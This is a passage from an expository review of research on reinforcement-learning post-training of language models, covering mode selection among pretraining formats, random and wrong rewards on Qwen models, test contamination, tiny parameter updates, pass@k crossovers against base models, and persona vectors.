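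Whether one format took over also depended on the training method. Zhao and colleagues tried expert iteration, in which a model generates many answers and researchers fine-tune on the correct ones. Each round used answers from the latest model but restarted the fine-tuning from the original base model. The formats shifted only mildly, and accuracy stayed lower than with reinforcement learning. A model pre-trained on eight passes over TinyGSM reached 60% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning but less than 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. They suspect that the restarts kept the shift from building up.

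### When the less accurate format wins

Increasing the number of passes over OpenMathInstruct1 from four to eight reversed the result. The model began with similar shares of the two formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and overall accuracy dropped. The reversal also occurred with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used.

A mixture of fixed modes can't easily explain this, because natural policy gradient always shifts the odds towards the more accurate of two modes if their accuracies stay constant. But a real network's modes share parameters, and the extra passes may have made answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format easier to reinforce. Whatever the cause, reinforcement learning can select a mode that makes the model worse.

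The billion-parameter model departed from the simple theory in another way. After pre-training on all three collections, it converged on prose, although at the start prose was the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM code. Its final accuracy was still higher than that of the smaller model trained on the same mixture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in natural language. For that to explain the result, prose must have improved during training, since it started out rarer and less accurate. When the mixture contained no OpenMathInstruct2, the larger model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's code instead.

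Improvement within a format is easiest to see in a model trained on only one. Zhao and colleagues pre-trained a small model on TinyGSM alone, without even the web pages, and reinforcement learning still raised its accuracy. Selection between sources can't explain this gain, because the model had only one source. The answers also followed TinyGSM's conventions more closely after reinforcement learning, such as copying the question into the start of the function and using one style of quotation mark. It is hard to see how consistent quotation marks would improve arithmetic, even if the tidier answers could be called a mode of their own.

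The models that had seen TinyGSM most often during pre-training gained the most from reinforcement learning. This is also hard to explain if the training mainly moved probability to the TinyGSM format, because those models should then have had the least left to gain.

Some of the improvement carried over to harder problems. After training on GSM8K questions, the billion-parameter models did better on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Scores rose from 33.4% to 43.6% for the model with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 in its mixture, and from 4.8% to 9.6% for the one with TinyGSM as its only collection of solutions. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to classify the errors that training had corrected. Most were misread questions or mistakes in algebra and logic, and fewer were arithmetic slips. But the models hardly improved on the 2022–2024 AIME competitions with a single attempt.

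### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, observed a similar takeover in a much larger model, even with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 300 steps. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained the following:

| What the reward depended on | Gain in percentage points |
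|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting something in the answer box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers picked problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded the model for giving that answer. For the random reward, they used the equivalent of a coin toss. With either reward, the scores of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or fell.

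The difference seems to come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency, before this training, to write Python code in its answers. It did this in 65% of them and predicted the output each time, because it could not run the code. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly concluded that the distance was 3√13. After training with random or wrong rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers.

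Shao and colleagues also recorded the method and result for each test problem after 150 steps. Their counts give these percentages:

| | Before training | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that use code | 65 | 82 | 47 |
| Accuracy of answers with code | 61 | 62 | 74 |
| Accuracy of answers without code | 28 | 80 | 82 |
| Overall accuracy | 49.4 | 65.0 | 78.2 |

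(The paper also gives 35% for the accuracy without code before training, but only 28% agrees with the overall score.)

Random rewards left the accuracy of code answers almost unchanged, as mode selection predicts. But if both methods had kept their original accuracies, the larger share of code would have added only 5.6 of the 15.6 points. Selection explains more of the gain when problems are tracked individually. The model answered 78 more problems correctly, and 71 of that net gain came from problems on which it had switched methods, mostly from words to code. It seems to have become better at using each method where it worked, which average accuracies don't measure.

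With correct rewards, code instead became less common than before training, and answers in both code and words became more accurate. Of the 144 additional correct answers, only 68 came from problems on which the model had changed method, while 62 came from problems it answered in words both times. Some of those 62 may reflect finer modes that the comparison doesn't distinguish, since Shao and colleagues mention that training also made the model repeat itself less. But the experiment gives little reason to think that the choice between code and words explains most of the improvement from correct rewards.

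A prompt can show whether code causes the higher accuracy or merely accompanies it. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," its score rose by 15.0 points without further training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6. So the sentence helps models that have learned to reason well in code, rather than acting as a general cue for competence.

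Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers, but it was right 62% of the time without code and 40% of the time with it. The rewards that worked for this model made code less common, and almost 94% of the gain came from problems on which it switched from code to words. In both Qwen models, successful training often moved answers to the method that was already more accurate, though that method differed between the two.

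### How a random reward can favour a common habit

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Otherwise, a random reward should have no systematic effect, because it makes every kind of answer more likely as often as it makes it less likely. GRPO updates a model several times on one batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%.

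If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, a 20% rise would take it above 1, so clipping never stops an increase. But clipping can stop a decrease once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so on balance a common token becomes more common. This form of sharpening raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score only because the model's most common method is a good one.

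When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although individual runs could still rise or fall by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, and proposed clipping as the explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a competing view that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a training signal and that the strength of the model matters more. Proponents cite gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

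Gan and Isola suggest another partial explanation. They added random noise to the parameters of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and compared each altered copy with the original on GSM8K. No altered copy of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, matched or beat the original, but 64% of the altered copies of the 32-billion-parameter model did. If so many random changes are harmless or helpful, an update in an arbitrary direction has a fair chance of raising the score. But this doesn't explain why the gains in Shao and colleagues' runs depended on clipping.

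### Had Qwen already seen the test?

The gains on MATH-500 may also come from memorised questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), argue that Qwen2.5's pre-training data contained material from popular mathematics tests. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that can reproduce a question may well have memorised the answer too. Wu and colleagues therefore generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

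*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this with the hypothesis that random and wrong rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This would still be mode selection, with recall as the winning mode, but the higher score would not be evidence of how well the model solves new problems.

The AIME results lend some support to the charge. On the 2024 competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with either random or wrong rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a 4.5-point change is little more than one question.

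Stored answers can't be the full explanation, though. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered familiar questions correctly when the numbers in them changed, but stopped using code when the questions were retold with a different story. The model may have memorised procedures for familiar kinds of question, which is somewhere between reciting an answer and general reasoning.

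*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that contamination has turned up only in test sets such as MATH-500. The paper's training problems came from sources that aren't on Qwen2.5-Math's published list. This answers only part of the objection, because clean training problems don't make a contaminated test more reliable.

More recent work weakens the claim that only Qwen benefits from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment on an intermediate version of OLMo 2 in which the "questions" were strings of random tokens. When these came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, 500 steps of random rewards raised accuracy on real held-out problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

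Neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any mathematics, so the useful behaviour must have come from the model, and the instruction must have brought it out. Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the instruction also asked for the final answer on a specially marked line. The result doesn't rule out contamination in Qwen's MATH-500 scores, but it shows that random rewards can produce large gains without any real problems to train on.

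Researchers hadn't settled the dispute by October 2026. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies use different prompts, clipping and models. It reports agreement, however, that almost any reward can look useful on a test older than the model. The gains from random rewards on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence about reasoning. The Python prompt result is somewhat better evidence that changing the method matters, though it comes from the same possibly contaminated test.

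### How small a change is enough

If post-training mostly selects existing modes, it shouldn't need to change a model much. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a change would be enough. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original parameters fixed and adds corrections along random directions chosen before training. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only a few numbers that set the strength of these corrections. Many layers can share the same number, so a single number can alter the whole network, but only along the directions already chosen.

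The table shows accuracy in percent for an instruction-tuned model and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model that Shao and colleagues used:

| Model | Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
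| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 65.5 | 63.6 | 13.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 196 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 392 | 86.0 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | All 7.6 billion | 90.2 | 80.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |

Training thirteen numbers gave the instruction-tuned model about two thirds of its average gain from full training. At 16 bits each, they hold 208 bits, far too few to store much mathematical knowledge. Training lasted only three passes through the problems, so the result doesn't depend on an enormous search. Morris and colleagues propose that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers.

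However, the instruction-tuned model had already been through a good deal of post-training. The base model needed 392 numbers to get 70% of its average gain, and those numbers produced only half of its gain on AIME 2024. The remaining improvement on hard problems may require larger changes, or it may be harder to reach along random directions.

In a separate test on GSM8K, training just 13 parameters raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Morris and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes a model absorb the details of someone else's solutions, including those that don't matter. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and the reward adds at most one bit of information for each. A very small update may be enough to make the model favour some of its existing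 answers over others, but not to teach it a new way of writing.

That test also shows how much starting scores can vary. Morris and colleagues' table takes its untrained scores from another study and lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K instead of 76%, so the gain from 13 numbers is either 15 points or less than 4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 63.6% on MATH-500 in the table but at 49.4% in Shao and colleagues' experiments. That 14-point difference is about two thirds of what random rewards added. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by Shao's group, a prompt unrelated to the task raised this model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, so some of the apparent learning may be recovery from an unfavourable prompt.

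Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Training fewer than five parameters barely changed Llama's score. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, so the same contamination could partly explain why the smallest updates worked on Qwen.

Gan and Isola found that noise raised a score by at least five percentage points more often in larger models, so larger models' tolerance of damage doesn't fully explain the pattern. But the altered copies were mostly specialists. Among 500 copies compared on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, those that did well on one task often did badly on others. This specialisation increased with model size.

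If the strong version of the argument were right, we would expect more generalists, because a competent author should be good at many related things. Random noise differs from post-training and may disturb particular skills without changing the simulated author. Still, the nearby improvements look more like a collection of separate habits than a single competent persona that could be selected.

Gan and Isola also found that variety in the training data matters. They trained a small network to continue several kinds of curves, such as waves, steps and straight lines, and then added noise to its parameters. The noisy copies continued a test line in many ways, and some followed it closely. A network trained only on straight lines already continued the line almost perfectly, which left no room for improvement. Noisy copies of an untrained network were useless. This resembles the argument from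 mixed authors, but it doesn't require authors or differences in skill.

### Modes that came from other models

GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama wrote the solutions in Zhao and colleagues' three collections, and the researchers mixed these solutions into the pre-training text without special markers. Larger base models also learn from model-written text. Zhao and colleagues point out that Qwen's pre-training included synthetic mathematics and code that Alibaba hasn't released, and Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math learned its coding habit from many worked solutions of that kind. Web pages collected since 2022 also contain conversations between people and chatbots.

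A recent base model's modes therefore include the styles of earlier post-trained models as well as those of human authors. If a developer fills the pretraining corpus with an assistant's solutions, later reinforcement learning may select a way of answering that the assistant acquired in its own post-training. This would be mode selection in the new model, but it wouldn't show that human writing alone had supplied the skill.

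Synthetic text also makes it difficult to tell whether a model is adopting a format or imitating an author, because each author in the experiment had its own format. One could describe the billion-parameter model's move to prose as imitation of Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable of the three models that wrote the solutions, but the smaller model moved to GPT-3.5's code. Separating format from author would require solutions in the same format from a strong model and a weak one. If reinforcement learning then favoured the strong model's manner on new problems, that would be the kind of evidence that the strong version of the claim currently lacks.

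For now, the middle version fits these experiments best, because the modes that visibly win are formats and methods, such as Python code or prose. It explains the rapid takeovers in small models well, along with part of the effect of random rewards on Qwen. It doesn't explain why a model with only one source of solutions improves, or why both of Qwen's methods improve under correct rewards.

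## Many attempts against one in mathematics and code

In one of Zhao and colleagues' small models, pass@64 fell slightly as a single format came to dominate its outputs. Yue and colleagues found a similar loss in much larger models. After RLVR, these models were more accurate with one attempt, but their base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't enable it to solve new problems.

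### The comparison

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. They also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models built on Qwen that did well on AIME 2024. The tests ranged from GSM8K's word problems to the AIME, and included Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate problems in mathematics and science.

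The models answered each problem between 128 and 1,024 times, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. This top-p setting restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together have 95% of the probability. Base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples, because examples might have improved the base models' reasoning. Without examples, base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers, which lowers their pass@1 and makes RLVR's gain look larger. This matters less when a model has hundreds of attempts.

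These settings also exclude rare tokens. Sampling software usually applies the temperature first and top-p second. If one token has a probability of 0.86 and the only alternative has 0.14, a temperature of 0.6 raises the first above 0.95, and top-p then removes the second. A solution that depends on the second token will never appear, however many samples the researchers draw. A model can therefore fail every attempt at a problem and still assign some probability to a correct solution.

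The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points, or some 24 problems, at 128 attempts. In the Oat-Zero and DAPO comparisons on AIME 2024, the trained model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt, but the base model eventually overtook it.

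Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on programming tests, including 279 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, and on mathematics problems with images. But the models they started from had already been instruction-tuned or trained on a stronger model's solutions, so RLVR may affect a base model differently.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection and on MATH-500. The scores are percentages:

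| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

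Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same period and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Most of the held-out improvement came in the first 150 steps, when pass@1 rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by 0.8. That 0.8-point drop amounts to about seven problems and could be due to chance.

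Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, with GRPO evaluated at step 150. Three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH-500. So training can raise pass@1 a lot before it reduces coverage much.

### Where the trained models' solutions come from

A trained model can solve some new problems and still have a lower pass@256, if it loses a larger number of old ones. Yue and colleagues therefore listed the problems that each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a slice of LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, having lost four and gained one.

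They then tested whether the base model was likely to produce the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers each from the base model and the trained model to two AIME problems. They then measured the base model's perplexity on these answers, where a perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. Its perplexity on the trained model's answers was similar to its perplexity on the more predictable of its own answers, as we would expect if training had sharpened the base model's distribution.

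Two problems are a very small sample, though, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can stay low even when an answer depends on a few very unlikely steps. Suppose the base model gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of 0.9, so the perplexity is 1.11. If five of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 1.19, but the probability of the whole answer falls by a factor of about 600 trillion. A trained model could have learned to produce those five tokens, and its answer would still have low perplexity under the base model.

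Less variety in the trained model's answers explains only part of its loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, matched the base model's. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, this took a temperature of 0.9. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so adding randomness to every token choice doesn't bring back the particular solutions that training has made rare.

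A KL penalty didn't preserve coverage either. With a small penalty, pass@1 was about the same as without one, but pass@128 was much lower. In Zhao and colleagues' small models, by contrast, a stronger penalty had kept pass@64 steady. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight helped a little, but the base model still scored higher with enough attempts.

### What a crossover requires

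Suppose post-training made a model use one competent mode, and this mode was at least as accurate on every problem as the base model's mixture. The chance of solving a problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. This increases with p, so the trained model would do at least as well as the base model at every k. The base model can overtake it only if the trained model is less likely than the base model to solve some problems in one attempt.

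A small example shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.529 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Training more than doubles pass@1, but the base model is ahead from the fifth attempt onward. After 100 attempts, the base model has almost certainly solved both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

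Mode selection alone can produce these numbers. Suppose the base model uses one mode a third of the time, which solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The rest of the time it uses another mode, which never solves A but solves B in 7.5% of attempts. If training makes the model always use the first mode, the success rates change exactly as in the table, although neither mode has become better or worse. The first mode is far more accurate on average, so it earns more reward even though it never solves B.

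Pass@256 depends heavily on how complete the takeover is. If the second mode keeps a weight of 0.05, the model still solves B in about 0.4% of attempts, which gives it a 62% chance of solving B at least once in 256. So a drop in pass@256 means that success rates on some problems have become very small, because a fall from 5% to 2% would barely change it.

Sharpening produces almost the same result without any modes. Suppose that on A the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, while on B the correct answer has 0.05 and a single wrong answer has 0.95. Raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives a success rate of 0.92 on A and less than 0.00001 on B. Sharpening raises the probability of the most common answer, which is correct on A and wrong on B.

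Training that rewards only correct answers can still make a correct answer less likely. At a success rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change parameters that all problems share. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) proposes that these changes can make a rare correct solution disappear before training has reinforced it.

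In support, Zhou reports that GRPO lowered pass@256 by an average of 39 points across three training runs on problems that the base model rarely solved but could solve with repeated sampling. A penalty that kept the model close to its starting point on risky problems prevented most of the loss. These results need independent confirmation. The paper's average Omni-MATH scores for GRPO at k = 1 and k = 256 are identical to those Yue and colleagues published for a single run. It also lists 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 in total, without explaining the difference.

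### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Some of the base models' extra successes in mathematics may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers were just lucky. They looked at GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where luck should matter most. The base model had 25 such problems and reached a correct answer through sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them. The trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without writing out any reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

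One base model solution that Yue and colleagues present as correct shows how difficult such judgements are. The model has to find how many of 900 residents own all four of the given items. It first gets a negative number of people, dismisses this as impossible and tries again. Its final approach is sound, but it totals the residents' possessions as 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel and the model reaches the correct answer, 73, but a strict marker would reject the solution.

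Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a much larger scale, comparing DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k except that c counts only attempts in which both the answer and the chain of thought, the written reasoning, are correct. Another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged each piece of reasoning several times, and the researchers checked some of its harder decisions themselves.

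Under ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up or moved ahead. When Wen and colleagues also required correct reasoning, DAPO-32B beat the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correctly reasoned solutions too, and DAPO-32B showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers differ too much from DAPO's training problems.

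This weakens the case for a loss of reasoning ability on the AIME, but it comes from one pair of models and an imperfect judge. The judge had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may favour full, explicit solutions like those of a trained model over valid but terse ones. Each AIME has so few problems that the lead may come from just a handful. Luck also can't easily explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

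Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that RLVR favours sound reasoning, even though it rewards only the answer. If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce a right answer, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage in GRPO and flawed reasoning a negative one. For example, if sound reasoning produces a right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time, and a fifth of attempts use sound reasoning, the expected advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36.

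The proof requires only that the model already produces some sound reasoning, which training then makes more frequent, so it is compatible with the view that RLVR selects from reasoning the model could already produce. Training also doesn't remove all flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly on nearly every attempt after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers still relied on faulty reasoning.

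### How many attempts are too many

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which k, the number of attempts, is too large to be informative. The starting model solved every question in a set of probability problems within 8,192 attempts. But the answers took only 30 different values, so random guessing among them would score almost 99% with 128 attempts.

Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, which they call Cover@τ. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of these shares:

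pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so pass@256 mostly reflects whether a model solves a problem at all. The formula also generalizes the crossover argument. If a trained model has at least as many problems above every threshold as the base model, it does at least as well at every k. A crossover therefore means the base model is ahead at some threshold, usually a very low one.

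On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, GRPO raised the average share of problems solved in at least 20% of attempts from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved in at least 80% of attempts from 1.1% to 12.0%. On the probability questions, the starting model did well at thresholds below 1%, but its score dropped sharply at 2.5%. The starting model was an instruction-tuned Qwen model, so again these results don't describe a true base model.

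*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 so that lucky guesses don't dominate. This is sensible for comparing products, since few users will want an assistant that is right once in 200 tries. But a limit of 32 would hide many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found. To learn whether the base model could already produce a solution, researchers have to look for rare successes and then rule out luck. A 1% success rate is weak evidence when there are 30 possible answers, because guessing could produce it, but much stronger evidence when the answer is a working program.

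### What longer training removes

The losses at large k may come from training too long on problems the model can already solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight answers per problem in each epoch. If a model gets one of the eight right, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate its chance of failing 256 attempts in a row is around one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it can make other solutions, and solutions to other problems, less likely.

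Yuan and colleagues tested the model on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after epoch 5 would have prevented only about half of the total drop in pass@256. The base model averaged 79.7%, and the rest of the drop came in the first five epochs, while pass@1 rose by almost 11 points.

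Yuan and colleagues also tracked 976 problems from these two tests and AIME 2025. Before training, the model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 attempts and failed the other 265 every time. After 20 epochs, it could solve 38 of those 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems, and Yuan and colleagues argue that such a fall isn't good evidence that RLVR teaches nothing new.

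Many of the 38 gains may be noise, though. If training doesn't change a model's success rate on a problem, and the model succeeds only once in 256 attempts before training and 256 after, that success is as likely to come after training as before. Only 17 of the 38 problems had at least two correct answers after training, three had at least five, and one had at least ten. With five correct answers, the probability that all of them would come after training by chance is about 3%. The losses are less likely to be noise, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct answers before training.

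Even a real gain may not be a new ability. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If it does, and training then raises its success rate to 3%, the problem will look newly solvable even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. Checking this would require many more attempts from the base model on exactly these problems.

One of Yuan and colleagues' experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. With no correct answers to reward, training only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. This left more probability for everything else the model might write, which must be where the new successes came from.

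Their full method gives most of the weight to problems the model solved at most once in eight attempts. On all four tests it matched or beat the base model at k = 256, and it kept most of the gain in pass@1. On Minerva, for example, pass@1 rose from 24.4% to 37.1% and pass@256 from 80.9% to 81.1%. Reinforcement learning therefore need not cause the crossover. But these were single runs of one 7-billion-parameter model on one training set, and longer training on more varied tasks may give different results.

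### Why the gap says little about personas

Most of this evidence fits the weak version of the argument from mixed authors, in which post-training only makes some existing answers more probable. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the base model had solved 559 (94%) of the 597 problems that the trained model solved at least once after 20 epochs. This overlap supports the weak version more directly than the gap does. A gap shows that training made some solutions rarer, which could happen even if training also taught the model new ones.

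The gap counts against the simplest form of the strong version, in which post-training selects a competent author who is better at every problem. If that were so, the post-trained model would never fall behind its base, however many attempts both had. But the gap is consistent with a less simple form. A careful author may settle on one approach and repeat the same mistake every time, while careless authors try many approaches and occasionally find the answer. Selecting the careful author would then raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

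If that were the explanation, the base model's extra successes should often come from careless work. Wen and colleagues' AIME results fit this, since many of the base model's right answers followed from flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues' results fit it less well, because they checked solutions by hand and found sound ones for most of the hard problems they examined. Neither group checked whether the flawed solutions showed other signs of a careless author, such as sloppy notation or spelling mistakes. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether the curves come from a persona, a choice between code and prose, or sharpening that involves no modes.

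## Whether the modes inside the network are personas

Researchers can also look for personas in a network's activations. Karvonen's chess network played better when he moved its activations along a direction that represents the players' skill. If language models have a similar direction for an author's competence, and post-training moves their activations along it, that would strongly support the version of the argument in which the modes are personas.

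### Finding a direction and steering with it

For each token, every layer of a network produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activation. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers can find a direction for a trait such as sarcasm the way Karvonen found his skill vector, by subtracting the average activation over answers without the trait from the average over answers with it. Rescaling the difference to length one gives a vector v that points toward the trait.

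The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an activation h lies along this direction. It is computed by multiplying the matching entries of h and v and adding the results. Steering means replacing h with h + αv while the model writes, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. For example, in two dimensions, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 moves h to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the projection to 5.

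In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied this method to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure extracts the vector automatically from only a written description of the trait. Developers can use such vectors to both monitor and change a model's character. One of the traits was a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. This differs from inaccuracy, though the two sound close, because a model can make up less by admitting more often that it doesn't know, without solving any more problems.

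### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped personas together by having three post-trained models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. Each role had five prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer stayed in the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that stayed in it. They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation.

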